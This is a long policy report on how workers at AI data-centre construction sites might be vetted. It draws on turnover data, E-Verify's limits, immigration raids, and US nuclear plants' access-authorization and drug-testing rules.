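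In 2021, ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that Vogtle's independent monitors had found that about half of the experienced electricians moved from Unit 3 to Unit 4 had left the project. The monitors expected less experienced replacements to cause more faulty work. An average turnover rate can therefore hide heavy losses in the trade with the most sensitive access. At Hinkley, the workforce could reach 15,000, three times the forecast, according to the West Somerset Free Press. A vetting office sized for the original forecast would have been far too small, even if it had estimated turnover perfectly.

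Hours worked provide a check on the figure of 36,000 workers. Souders puts Abilene's total at nearly 20 million hours by June 2026, which would be only about 560 hours each for 36,000 people, or 14 full-time weeks. Olympic workers averaged roughly 1,700 hours. At that average, fewer than 12,000 people would have worked at Abilene so far, though the total will rise as building continues. The example campus is a bigger job, since 9,000 people working full time for three years would put in 54 million hours, or 1,500 for each of 36,000 workers. That is plausible for a long build that stays near its peak. For most campuses with a peak of 9,000, a total of between 20,000 and 40,000 workers seems reasonable, and 36,000 is towards the high end.

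New workers also arrive unevenly. Pitcock (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter* that more than 600 of the 2,700 workers at Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico joined in July 2026 alone. At the same proportion, a campus with 9,000 workers would take in about 2,000 people in a month, or some 90 each working day, nearly double the example campus's average of 48.

### Agency workers, travelling crews and camps

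Staffing agencies help contractors cover surges in demand for labour. The main security drawback is that nobody on site knows the workers for long. A supervisor who has just met a worker has no past behaviour to compare with, and so can't notice the changes that a supervisor of several years could. The agency knows more about the worker's past, but its staff may never visit the site.

There are few public figures on how many agency workers the campuses use. AI Now Institute's *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs*, a set of policy proposals from a research group that studies the social effects of AI, would require data centres to report each year how many full-time, subcontracted and temporary workers they have. It also proposes that operators employ their permanent staff directly. The proposals are meant to improve pay and working conditions, but they would also help security, because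 the company that controls access to the server halls would hold the personnel files.

Large campuses are often in places with too few local electricians and pipefitters, so crews travel from project to project. Pitcock counts nearly 700 New Mexico residents at Project Jupiter, which leaves about 2,000 workers from elsewhere, though some probably commute from El Paso, just across the Texas border.

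Searches of county records are less reliable for workers who move often. Screening companies use past addresses to decide which counties to search, and a few months in a motel or a shared rental may not appear among those addresses. The search then covers the county where the worker's family lives but misses some of the places where the worker has lived in the past few years.

Long-established crews partly make up for this. A foreman who has taken the same 12 pipefitters to five projects knows who drinks, who is in debt and who can be trusted with a live system, which no database records. This helps the owner only if the foreman would report a friend. NPSA recommends a confidential way to raise concerns, which is especially useful for these crews because their members may depend on one another for their next job.

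The workers also need housing. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports that data centres have caused a housing crisis in Abilene. On remote projects, companies often build camps with dormitories and canteens. A camp gives its operator a list of residents and makes it easier to notice that someone has disappeared. It also brings together thousands of strangers who know the same site, in the evenings and outside the owner's access controls. There seems to be no public evidence on whether camps make insider incidents more or less likely. Watching residents closely for security reasons would intrude on the only private life they have during the job.

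### What E-Verify can establish

About a quarter of US construction workers are immigrants. Most have permission to work, and many have lived in the country long enough to have the same kinds of records as anyone else. Screening is harder when a worker uses another person's identity or has spent most of their adult life abroad.

E-Verify can confirm from federal records that a name, date of birth and Social Security number belong to someone allowed to work. It can't always detect that a worker is using another person's details, because it displays an official photograph only for certain documents, such as passports and permanent resident cards, and a worker may lawfully choose others.

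The best-known estimate of this weakness dates from 2009, when the research company Westat evaluated E-Verify for the government using 2008 data. Westat estimated that the system wrongly confirmed about 54% of the unauthorised workers whose details employers submitted, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%. About 96% of the system's initial responses were still correct because most workers are authorised, so the high overall accuracy rate hid its poor performance on unauthorised workers. A later Westat study, using 2009 data, found that about 6% of the system's final rejections went to people who did have permission to work.

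The government has since improved the system, so these rates may not hold today, but the problem persists. In June 2025, immigration agents arrested more than 70 people at Glenn Valley Foods, a meat plant in Omaha, Nebraska, although the company used E-Verify.

A worker's use of a borrowed identity is a security problem as well as an immigration violation, because the screening company searches the criminal record, past addresses and employment of the person the identity belongs to. Every later check can be accurate and still be about the wrong person. A site owner that wants to know who is on site therefore needs strong proof of identity before it pays for other checks.

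A general contractor cannot use its own E-Verify account to check a subcontractor's employees. It can require subcontractors to use the system and then audit them, but it is again relying on records from further down the subcontracting chain.

### Records from other countries

A worker who arrived in Texas last year may have a clean American record only because it covers one year. Looking further back requires records from another country. Some governments issue police certificates only to the person concerned, some keep records locally or on paper, and privacy law may prevent an employer from asking. Names can change when they are written in a different alphabet. Countries also define crimes differently, and an authoritarian government may convict people for political activity or keep its own agents' records clean.

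Past jobs are just as hard to confirm, because the former employer may have closed or may have been a small subcontractor that paid in cash. A screening company can report that it was unable to verify a job, but that is weak evidence about the worker. An owner that rejects everyone with unverifiable years abroad will exclude many honest people, but if it accepts them all, it has in effect checked only their time in the United States.

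Government visa checks fill part of the gap. Consular officers generally take applicants' fingerprints and check their details against US criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, which private employers cannot search. But the campus owner sees only the visa, and the officer was deciding whether to allow travel to the United States, not access to a substation. A foreigner with no known record can pass both the visa check and the commercial one.

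### Specialists who come with the equipment

Some foreign workers come for a few weeks to work on a machine they specialise in. For example, a manufacturer of transformers, chillers or production equipment may send its own engineers to install and adjust what it has sold. When TSMC was building its first plant in Arizona, it brought in experienced staff from Taiwan on temporary E-2 visas, which are for investors from certain countries and their essential employees. Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction* (2023) reported that TSMC did not disclose how many were there.

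Other specialists come as business visitors. US rules allow B-1 visa holders to install, service or repair equipment bought from a foreign company, if the sales contract requires it and their pay comes from abroad. They may not do ordinary construction work, though they may supervise or train the people doing it. The boundary can be hard to see on a crowded site, where bolting a machine to the floor may count as installation but running a cable tray to it may count as construction.

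Because a foreign company employs these visitors, they generally do not go through Form I-9 or E-Verify. Their home employer is also the main source of information about them. Yet they often have both the expert knowledge of a system and the direct access to it that make serious tampering possible. A thorough search of an engineer's past in Seoul or Munich may take longer than the visit. For short visits, it is more practical to verify identity with the manufacturer, limit the visitor's access to the one machine, and provide an escort who understands the work well enough to notice something odd.

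### The raid in Georgia

The confusion over visiting specialists led to a diplomatic crisis on 4 September 2025, when several hundred federal, state and local officers entered the construction site of a battery plant in Ellabell, Georgia, a joint venture of the South Korean companies Hyundai and LG Energy Solution. Their search warrant named four people, but they detained 475, more than 300 of them South Korean. Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that led the operation, called it the largest at a single site in its history.

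Officials said the operation followed a months-long investigation. Steven Schrank, the agent in charge, said some of the workers had crossed the border illegally, some had overstayed visas, and others had entered under a visa waiver that did not allow them to work. He described a network of subcontractors who hired further subcontractors. Hyundai said it directly employed none of the people detained. LG said 47 were its employees and about 250 worked for its partner companies.

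Lawyers for some of the workers disputed the government's account, saying their clients had come to install or calibrate specialised equipment, which the business visitor rules allow. Images of workers in chains caused anger in South Korea. After a week in detention, 316 South Koreans and 14 people of other nationalities flew to Seoul on a chartered aircraft. The flight left a day late because President Trump wanted to know whether the workers would stay to train Americans. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected a delay of at least two to three months. Later that month, US officials told their South Korean counterparts that business visitors could install, service and repair equipment for Korean investments.

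The operation was about permission to work, and officials did not accuse the detained workers of spying or sabotage. It is relevant to vetting because of the gaps in what the companies knew. Georgia requires private employers with more than ten employees to use E-Verify, but the plant's owners could learn little from this about people who worked for foreign firms and had entered as visitors. If the owners had kept a single list of everyone on site, with each person's employer, visa and tasks, they could have found many of the doubtful cases themselves and defended the lawful ones with documents.

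A raid can weaken screening by creating a sudden demand for replacements. At the example campus's average of 48 new files a day, vetting 475 replacements would take up about ten working days of the vetting office's capacity, on top of the usual arrivals. Replacing the specialists would take much longer, because few other people know the machines.

### Arrests near data centre sites

Data centres have so far seen nothing on that scale. The only publicly reported case at an AI megasite in 2026 appears to be the January arrest of two people driving dump trucks to Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The first reports conflicted on how closely the site was involved. Insurance Journal (2026) described officers targeting the construction site and cited a witness who had seen unmarked vehicles at its perimeter. An unnamed source said that local law enforcement had asked ICE for help over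 undocumented workers. But Singh (2026), in *US immigration officers arrest two people driving dump trucks to Meta site*, reported that, according to the sheriff's office, ICE agents had assisted with traffic stops and never entered the site.

Delivery drivers are easy to overlook in a vetting plan because they may work for a haulage firm several contracts away and spend only minutes on site. The arrests do not show that either driver was a threat to the campus.

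A larger operation might resemble raids on other building projects. In September 2026, ICE arrested at least 49 construction workers in two operations at a hospital project in Danville, Pennsylvania, according to immigration advocates quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At least 41 of the arrests came as workers left the site at about 5 p.m. A general contractor may get no warning. After a 2025 raid on a student housing project in Tallahassee, Florida, the company in charge said that it had no advance knowledge of the raid and that the investigation was unrelated to the company, Construction Dive reported.

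### Immigration status and security risk

A worker's immigration status determines whether they may lawfully take the job, but it is poor evidence of whether they would steal a server or damage a cooling system. A citizens-only rule would not have stopped Snowden, Martin or Childs, the insiders from government cases, because all three were Americans. Two of them had also passed the checks for a security clearance.

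Immigration status can still affect security in two ways. A worker using a false identity has defeated the background check, whatever the motive, and anyone who finds out can blackmail them. A foreign government can also pressure a worker whose parents or children live within its reach, though it can do the same to a naturalised citizen with relatives there. Both concerns depend on the worker's circumstances and access. They justify closer scrutiny of a foreign engineer who can reach the power controls, but very little extra scrutiny of a foreign bricklayer.

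US law also generally bars employers from rejecting citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. US nuclear plants have their own rules for foreign nationals, but AI data centres have no general equivalent. Fear of immigration enforcement may make workers less willing to report a theft or a suspicious stranger, which would deprive an owner of one of its cheapest sources of warning.

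In the Persian Gulf, excluding foreign workers would leave almost nobody to build an AI megasite. Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Foreigners, many of them from South Asia, make up nearly all of the UAE's construction workforce, and employers commonly house them in large camps.

The UAE can verify foreign workers' identities more easily than an American contractor can, because it fingerprints foreign residents and issues them identity cards. Their histories are harder to check. In February 2018 the UAE began requiring foreigners applying for work visas to provide a certificate of good conduct, usually from their home country, but it suspended the rule less than two months later. Many migrant workers in the Gulf also arrive in debt to the recruiters who found them the job, which gives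 them a strong reason to keep quiet about problems on site and makes them vulnerable to bribery.

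## How do nuclear power plants decide who may enter unescorted?

A US nuclear power plant has much the same staffing problem as an AI megasite, but has only a few weeks to deal with it. Every 18 to 24 months, the operator shuts down a reactor to refuel it and do maintenance that is impossible while it runs. For this refuelling outage, it brings in hundreds of specialists, sometimes more than a thousand, including pipefitters, electricians and welders. Most work for contractors and travel from plant to plant. Each extra day of the outage costs the operator a day's electricity sales, so it has little time for background checks, even though these workers will be close to safety equipment.

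The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, requires each operator to have an access authorization programme for deciding who may enter unescorted. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) sets out what the programme must contain. *Access Authorization Programs*, a summary on the NRC's website, dates the rule to 1991. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC tightened the requirements through orders to the plants, and in 2009 it added stricter requirements to the rule.

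The rule applies to anyone who will have unescorted access to a plant's protected area, which is the guarded zone around the reactor, or to the vital areas inside it, which contain the equipment most important to safety. It also applies to anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even remotely. A network administrator who never visits the plant therefore needs the same authorization as a welder who works next to the reactor. A comparable rule for AI megasites would cover both an electrician in the server hall and a remote engineer who can control the cooling system.

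### The standard and who applies it

A programme must give "high assurance" that the people it admits are "trustworthy and reliable". Under the rule, this means they must not pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to national defence and security, including through radiological sabotage (deliberate damage that endangers the public with radiation). The rule sets no pass mark or acceptable error rate. High assurance is less strict than it sounds, because the NRC's commissioners have treated it as equivalent to "reasonable assurance" when deciding how much regulation is appropriate.

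A named person at the plant, the reviewing official, must decide whether to grant a worker unescorted access. The official cannot grant access until all the required information is in, but may refuse it as soon as something disqualifying turns up.

Contractors may do most of the work that leads to the decision. In *Trusted Security Screening Services for the Nuclear Market*, the engineering and staffing company Day & Zimmermann advertises more than 10,000 investigations a year for nuclear utilities. A plant can accept a contractor's whole screening programme if it meets the requirements, but only the licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating licence, may grant unescorted access. On a data centre project, however, a staffing agency may in effect make that decision.

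The licensee must also check the outside firms that do background screening. Their investigators must pass checks of identity, local criminal records, credit, character and three years of employment. The licensee audits the firms about once a year, and its contracts must allow it to audit them and their subcontractors without notice.

### The investigation

Suppose the electrician from the Texas campus applies for work on a refuelling outage and has never worked at a nuclear plant. Before the investigation starts, the electrician signs a form consenting to it and allowing the plant to share the results with others in the industry. The electrician can inspect the information and correct mistakes, and can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal ends the application and other plants can see that it happened.

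The electrician then gives a personal history, which must include any previous denial of access at a nuclear plant. The plant can refuse access to anyone who lies or leaves out required information. An applicant who hides a denial is likely to be caught, because plants share records of them.

To verify identity, the investigator must at least confirm that the Social Security number belongs to the electrician and, for a foreign national, that the claimed immigration status is correct. The plant also compares the claimed identity with the results of the fingerprint check, if they are available. This comparison can expose a false name only if the FBI already has the person's prints on file, so it supplements the other evidence but can't replace it.

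The employment check covers the past three years, or the time since the applicant's eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. For the most recent year, investigators must contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, they contact the employer for whom the applicant worked longest in each calendar month. They ask about conduct as well as dates, including why the applicant left and whether the employer would rehire them. They also find out what the applicant did while unemployed. The check suits tradespeople who move often, because a six-week agency job counts as much as a permanent one.

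Former employers often don't reply. If one refuses or has not answered within three business days, the investigator records this and confirms the job through at least one alternate source not already used in the investigation. This keeps one unresponsive employer from holding up an application, though the alternate source may know that the applicant worked there but not why they left. The rule requires a "best effort" on employment history rather than a complete record.

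The investigator also reviews the electrician's full credit history, which can reveal misuse of a Social Security number or heavy debts that can make a person easier to bribe. The rule sets no minimum credit score, so the reviewing official has to decide how much a debt matters. If someone has lived abroad and has less than seven years of American credit history, the investigator must document all attempts to get financial information from the other country. If those attempts produce nothing, the plant has to decide with less evidence.

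References then speak to the applicant's reputation for honesty and reliability. They can't be close relatives or live with the applicant.

The plant then takes the electrician's fingerprints for the FBI check. Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.57 (*Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*), it sends them to the NRC, which forwards them to the FBI and returns the results. The reviewing official considers the whole criminal record that comes back, which usually covers more than a commercial report. People who already hold an active security clearance don't need to give fingerprints.

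The fingerprint rule also limits how a plant may use the results. The plant can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. Before a final refusal, it must show the applicant the FBI record and allow at least ten days to begin a challenge. Arrest records are often incomplete, and without these protections a mistake could keep someone out of the industry.

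The last part of the assessment is psychological. Every new applicant takes a standardized written test for signs of personality disturbance or mental illness that could affect trustworthiness or reliability. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets the score thresholds in advance. A clinical interview is required if an applicant's scores cross a threshold or if the job is among the most sensitive, such as reactor operator, armed guard or administrator of the plant's networks. Applicants also take a drug and alcohol test under the separate fitness-for-duty rules.

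### The decision

The operator can base a decision on the information for only 30 days, so it can't stockpile investigations months before an outage. If the official refuses access, the plant must tell the applicant why, accept further information and offer an impartial internal review on request, but the applicant stays out in the meantime.

A nuclear plant can escort a visitor whom nobody has vetted, but it may not admit someone another plant has refused, even under escort, until that person has passed the full process for new applicants. An AI megasite that escorted everyone without clearance would treat a worker with a known history of theft the same as one whose papers had not arrived.

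### After the plant grants access

Everyone with unescorted access takes part in behavioural observation from the first day. They complete training in what to look for, pass an exam, and take a refresher or another exam about once a year. They must report worrying behaviour by anyone else in the programme, including managers. The report goes to the reviewing official, who reassesses the reported person's access and must suspend or end it if there is reason to doubt their trustworthiness or reliability.

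Workers must also report their own arrests, charges, convictions and other legal actions that could lead to jail or require a court appearance. Parking violations and speeding tickets don't count. The reviewing official has to consider the case on the day the report arrives. Until the next records check, plants depend largely on workers to report these events honestly.

For people who stay longer, the Code of Federal Regulations adds periodic reviews. A supervisor reviews each worker every year, with an interview if the supervisor has had too little contact with the worker to form an opinion. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. People in the most sensitive jobs have these checks every three years and a new psychological assessment every five. They include the managers who grant access, the people who search for contraband, and the groups that always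 need an interview.

Fewer people may enter the vital areas. The plant keeps a list for each one, limited to people who still need to go there for their work. The manager who directs that work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. An AI megasite could copy this cheaply for its server halls and control rooms, since it already has to record which badges open which doors.

The annual and five-yearly reviews work better for permanent staff than for short-term workers. Someone on site for a four-week outage will leave before an annual review or a repeat records check is due, so nearly all monitoring comes from colleagues and supervisors, many of whom may belong to the same travelling crew.

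### From one plant to the next

The rule allows a plant to rely on what another plant has already found about a worker. Repeating the whole process at every plant would take too long during an outage season. Most outages are in spring and autumn, when demand for electricity is low, and an electrician may finish at one plant on Friday and be due at another a week later. If the worker's previous access ended on good terms, how much the second plant has to repeat depends on how long the worker has been without access.

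| Time without access | What the next plant must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent, a personal history and proof of identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Update the background investigation, but it may finish the employment check within five business days after the worker returns |
| More than 365 days but less than three years | Update the investigation, check employment since the last access, and repeat the psychological assessment |
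| Three years or more | Treat the worker as a new applicant |

An electrician who goes straight from one spring outage to the next is in the first row, and one who returns in the autumn is usually in the second. In the second case, the plant accepts a small risk to save time, because it can let the worker in before hearing from their employers between the two outages. If circumstances outside the plant's control delay the employment check, the plant has another five business days to complete it, provided it knows of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years. After that, it must suspend access until the check is complete.

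The second plant may not need new fingerprints either. If the worker asks in writing, the first plant can transfer the FBI record, and the second plant verifies that it belongs to the same person. Nuclear workers can therefore reuse their vetting history at a new site, which data centre workers usually cannot do.

A plant or contractor that learns something that could count against a worker must notify, on the same day, the reviewing official at any other plant where that worker currently has access. If a plant suspends someone's access only because its own paperwork is late, it must not describe the suspension to others as a denial. Otherwise, the administrative delay would count against the worker in the industry's shared records.

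### The shared database

The utilities began to build shared records before the access rule existed. *The Nuclear Employee Data System (NEDS)*, a 1985 paper, describes a central computer system intended to give utilities the information they needed to grant transient workers unescorted access. The Personnel Access Data System (PADS) was the system that lasted. Areva, which administered PADS at the time, reported in a 2010 notice, *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing*, that a group of utilities agreed on the system's rules in 1988 and had it running by 1989. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, took over its supervision in 1994.

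PADS held confirmations of background checks, fitness-for-duty information, training records and radiation doses. In 2010 it covered all 104 US reactors and more than 400,000 workers. The worker count probably includes everyone with a record, not just people with current access, and no newer figure appears to be public. PADS may no longer cover every plant. Rennhack (2022), in *FFD...PAD*, a post on a forum for nuclear workers, wrote that two large operators, Entergy and NextEra, did not use it, though a forum post is weak evidence.

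Plants can rely on each other's records in a shared database such as PADS only if they all mean the same thing by "cleared". NEI (2014) organized its guide to access authorization around sharing through PADS, and plants that join PADS sign an agreement to follow the guide. A later NEI bulletin, *EB 16-26a*, recommended standardizing access requirements for temporary workers and employees so that meeting them would take less time, which suggests that differences between plants were still causing delays.

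The only published processing time appears to come from North Highland, a consulting firm advertising its own work. It reported that a project for one client cut average processing time for outage workers to 2.25 days, saving 49,815 hours of paid time, worth more than $2.49 million, in one autumn season. The 2.25 days seem to cover training and other formalities at the plant, but not the background investigation, much of which a contractor can do before workers arrive.

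There also seems to be no public figure for the cost of a complete investigation, including references, employers and a psychological test. The fingerprint check alone has cost $32 per person since February 2024, according to the NRC's *Licensee Criminal History Records Checks & Firearms Background Check Information*. The NRC calculated that fee from an FBI charge of $11.25 plus its own processing costs. The FBI has since raised its charge from $12 to $15, effective October 2026, according to *Fingerprint Fee Increase* from DPSST, Oregon's licensing agency for security guards. The NRC's fee may therefore have risen too.

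NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 73*, a 2025 document on the paperwork its security rules create, estimates a volume of about 50,000 fingerprint cards a year, including some from research reactors and other licensees. The example campus, with 36,000 workers over three years, would add 12,000 a year, or about a quarter of the present volume. Five such campuses at once would more than double the present volume.

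### Foreign nationals

The outage workforce also includes engineers from foreign equipment makers, and plants have had trouble confirming these engineers' immigration status. In February 2026 the NRC issued a notice, RIS 2026-01, *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026), that reminds plants of their duties but creates no new requirements. "Non-immigrant" here means admitted to the country temporarily.

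In 2002 the NRC told plants to be more careful after one of them gave unescorted access, including to vital areas, to a person who had used a fraudulent Social Security number and an alien registration card. In October 2017 NRC and Homeland Security investigators found that several foreign nationals had received access to work at plants without the correct status. The cases show that even under a strict system, plants can admit people without properly checking their papers, though the NRC did not accuse any of these people of sabotage.

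The main instruction is that a plant must compare the worker's documents with a reliable independent source. It can use SAVE, a federal database of immigration records that the NRC has made available to plants since 2007. A plant employee enters the worker's name, date of birth and an identifying number, compares the photograph if the system displays one, and usually receives an answer within minutes. The check is free and can start before the worker arrives.

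If SAVE reports temporary permission to work, the plant has met the NRC's requirement and doesn't have to decide whether the person's visa allows that particular job. If SAVE reports no permission to work, the plant should normally refuse access, except for some business visitors. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026), the announcement of the notice, explains that the agency added a footnote about these visitors after plants pointed out that people without permission to take a job may still be allowed to conduct business. The dispute over the South Korean engineers at the battery plant in Georgia involved much the same distinction.

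Contractors cannot use SAVE, so the notice suggests E-Verify, which it calls comparable. E-Verify generally doesn't cover visiting specialists, so a plant can instead have a trained expert examine their documents and other evidence. In an urgent case, it can admit the visitor with an escort.

### Changes the NRC proposed in 2026

In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed loosening several parts of these checks under a presidential order to reduce regulatory burdens. Plants would still have to verify identity, but the rule would no longer prescribe how. Some approved methods, including independent confirmation of a foreign national's status, would remain in guidance. Four months earlier, the agency had reminded plants that this confirmation was compulsory.

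Plants would also stop repeating credit checks on people who already have access. The NRC considers the first credit check important but says experience shows that later ones add little, because criminal record updates and behavioural observation identify problems better. It gives no figures for this in its explanation. The change would have little effect on outage workers, who rarely stay long enough for a repeat check. Supervisors who see a worker often enough to form an opinion would no longer have to write an annual review.

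Plants would audit their own programmes every 36 months instead of every 24, and their contractors' programmes every 24 months instead of every 12. The NRC would still have contractors audited more often because plants see less of their work.

The most useful change for other industries may be the incentive for continuous vetting, meaning automatic record checks after a person has received access. The FBI's Rap Back subscription service notifies an organisation when new criminal activity appears on the record of someone whose fingerprints it has submitted. A plant that joined Rap Back or a similar government service, through an agreement with the NRC, could repeat its criminal checks and re-approve its vital area lists less often. The reviewing official could then learn of an arrest even if the worker did not report it. The service cannot flag workers who have no contact with the police,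 and many insiders have none before they act.

The NRC's March 2026 rules already allow some new reactors to run a lighter access programme if they can show a sufficiently low risk to the public. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) explains how to run one. These plants don't have to give workers psychological assessments, and can replace the full training in behavioural observation with brief advice on what to report. The June proposal would allow similarly lighter checks at other plants if they can show that no achievable act of sabotage would cause serious damage to the reactor core or spent fuel.

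Comments on the proposal were due by 27 July, but NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) extended the deadline. The agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so the existing checks still apply.

### What an AI company cannot copy on its own

An AI company could adopt much of this system now. It could contact every employer a worker had in the past year, ask for references, make the access decision itself and review its access lists every month. The FBI check, however, depends on a law that has no equivalent for AI data centres. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986, requires fingerprint checks for people with unescorted access to nuclear plants and opens the FBI's records for that purpose.

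Congress could pass a law authorizing FBI checks of workers at AI megasites, but a state might be able to act first. The FBI's standard fingerprint form, which the NRC quotes, lists state laws among the possible grounds for a check, and states already use such laws to license security guards. A state could in principle license people who work in the most sensitive parts of an AI megasite. A state agency, not the company, would receive the FBI record and decide whether to grant the licence, which might not be valid in other states.

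The NRC also checks whether nuclear plants follow their own procedures. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 162 security inspections in 2025 at power plants and two nuclear fuel facilities. Access authorization is one of the areas inspected. Inspectors made 64 findings, most of very low significance, and two led to stronger enforcement. The NRC withholds the details, so outsiders cannot tell how many findings concerned vetting. But it can fine an operator or suspend its licence, which gives a plant manager a reason to wait for a missing reference when an outage is running late. Managers of data halls that are behind schedule have no comparable reason unless the owner or a customer gives them one.

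The duty to share denials would be the hardest part to reproduce voluntarily. AI companies compete with one another, and a company that told the others it had rejected a worker could be sued by that worker. A register of rejected workers might also count as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would bring further legal duties. The nuclear rule addresses these problems by requiring workers to consent to sharing, giving them a way to contest a refusal, and obliging every plant to take part. The utilities started PADS by agreement two years before the access rule, so a group of data centre owners could begin the same way. But until membership was compulsory, an owner who had not joined could still hire a worker without learning that another owner had dismissed them for tampering.

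## How do nuclear sites treat construction workers and drug testing?

The NRC's access authorization rules apply to plants that have fuel. A reactor under construction has none for most of the build, so its construction workers don't have to pass the employer checks, fingerprinting and psychological test required of outage workers. The NRC instead requires a narrower fitness-for-duty programme, which includes drug testing, and only for workers who build or oversee the parts that matter for safety or security. This programme is probably the closest American precedent for screening thousands of tradespeople on a site that is not yet dangerous, and the NRC has collected its test results since 1990.

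### Five occasions for a test

The rules in 10 CFR Part 26 require reasonable assurance that workers are trustworthy and reliable, are not under the influence of any substance, legal or illegal, and have no mental or physical impairment that makes their work unsafe. They cover drug and alcohol tests, behavioural observation and limits on working hours. For instance, people in certain safety and security jobs may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24. Anyone who appears impaired must stop work at once, whatever the cause.

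Workers take drug and alcohol tests in five situations. The table gives draft results for 2021 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022), a presentation to the industry. Failures include positive results, refusals and tampered samples.

| Test | When it happens | Plant employees who failed | Contractors' workers who failed |
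|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-access | Before a worker gains or regains access | 46 of 7,825 (0.59%) | 687 of 55,219 (1.24%) |
| Random | Without warning, by chance selection | 79 of 28,575 (0.28%) | 195 of 16,953 (1.15%) |
| For cause | After signs of drug or alcohol use | 7 of 69 (10.1%) | 32 of 191 (16.8%) |
| Post-event | After a safety or security event | 0 of 75 | 3 of 285 (1.1%) |
| Follow-up | To confirm that someone is staying off drugs or alcohol | 17 of 2,284 (0.74%) | 34 of 2,732 (1.24%) |

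A site must carry out at least half as many random tests each year as it has people in the programme. Some people are selected more than once, so if the site does the minimum and spreads its tests evenly, someone who works there all year has about a 39% chance of a random test. An outage worker who stays four weeks has about a 4% chance. For short-term workers, the programme therefore depends mostly on the pre-access test, and they know when that is coming.

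Among plant employees in 2021, the failure rate in random tests was about half the rate in pre-access tests, as one would hope if the first test keeps drug users out. Among contractors' workers, the two rates were nearly the same. This may be because people who can stop using a drug for a while can pass a pre-access test, which they know is coming.

Random tests can also catch people whom nobody suspects, including reactor operators, who are among the most thoroughly vetted people in the industry and whose colleagues see them every day. Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, describes a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who was randomly tested in July 2025. The operator carried out reactor duties two days later because the result had not arrived. Eleven days after the test, the laboratory reported cocaine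 traces well above the limit. The operator applied to regain access two months later and failed again.

The alcohol limit falls the longer a person has been at work, because the body clears alcohol over time. Workers fail the test at a blood alcohol level of 0.04% or higher, at 0.03% after an hour at work, and at 0.02% after two hours. The two lower limits accounted for 38% of the 182 alcohol failures in 2021.

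Under NRC rules, a worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive test and for at least five years after a second. A worker who tries to cheat on a test permanently loses unescorted access.

### The lighter programme for builders

Subpart K of Part 26 sets out an optional, lighter programme for people who build safety- or security-related parts of a plant, or who direct that work. It covers work from pouring the foundations to testing the finished equipment. A site can replace random tests with fitness monitoring, in which trained monitors watch crews for signs of impairment. Part 26 generally does not cover people whose work has no connection with safety or security, such as a crew paving a car park.

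Some construction-site workers need nearly the full programme from the start. They include the security guards the NRC requires, quality inspectors, people who witness or certify the plant's official tests, and those who supervise or manage construction of safety-related parts. A company can put everyone who works on such parts into this stricter programme, or run it alongside subpart K.

The rules are therefore stricter for the people who check the work than for many of those who do it. This makes sense as protection against bad work, because a sober, careful inspector can find a faulty weld whether the welder was drunk, tired or unskilled, and a site has far fewer inspectors than welders. The approach protects less well against deliberate tampering, because the person responsible will try to hide it from the inspector.

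The limits on working hours do not apply to either group during construction. Yet they are meant to prevent situations like that of the electrical tester at Google's Belgian campus, who skipped protective clothing towards the end of a long day.

A nuclear site normally has to have full access authorization in place before it allows fuel into the protected area. The NRC reasons that fresh reactor fuel poses little danger to the public because it is only slightly enriched. The risk rises when workers load it into the reactor, where it can become intensely radioactive and a failure could damage the core. Until then, the NRC sees much less benefit in investigating the thousands of people on site. An AI megasite might similarly put full vetting in place before its servers arrive, though somebody could already have hidden a device in the building by then.

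The date when the full rules take effect also depends on the individual reactor. When Southern Nuclear, a power company, built two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, the plant's two older reactors were already running. The operating reactors had their own protected area under the full rules, while the construction site next to them was under the lighter ones. A fence between the two made this possible. That separation is harder to arrange in a data centre where a crew is installing racks in the same building as a hall that customers already use.

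### Three exemptions at Vogtle

Southern Nuclear chose to run the stricter programme and subpart K side by side on the very large project to build two new reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4. In December 2018 it asked the NRC for an exemption, saying that even subpart K was a costly and unnecessary burden for people it needed only briefly.

In June 2019, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted an exemption that let a limited number of workers at the Vogtle plant build safety- and security-related parts under escort instead of joining the fitness-for-duty programme (*Southern Nuclear Operating Company Inc; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant*, 2019). They could do so for up to 30 days in any 60. An electrician needed for a two-week job, for example, could start at once without taking the programme's drug test. Anyone who was going to stay longer than the limit had to join the programme.

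Southern Nuclear wanted this mainly to save time. Large projects have a critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the finish. If an unexpected problem came up on that path, the company could bring in specialists immediately, which it said could put a reactor into service sooner and lower construction costs. The NRC accepted that this flexibility was in the public interest.

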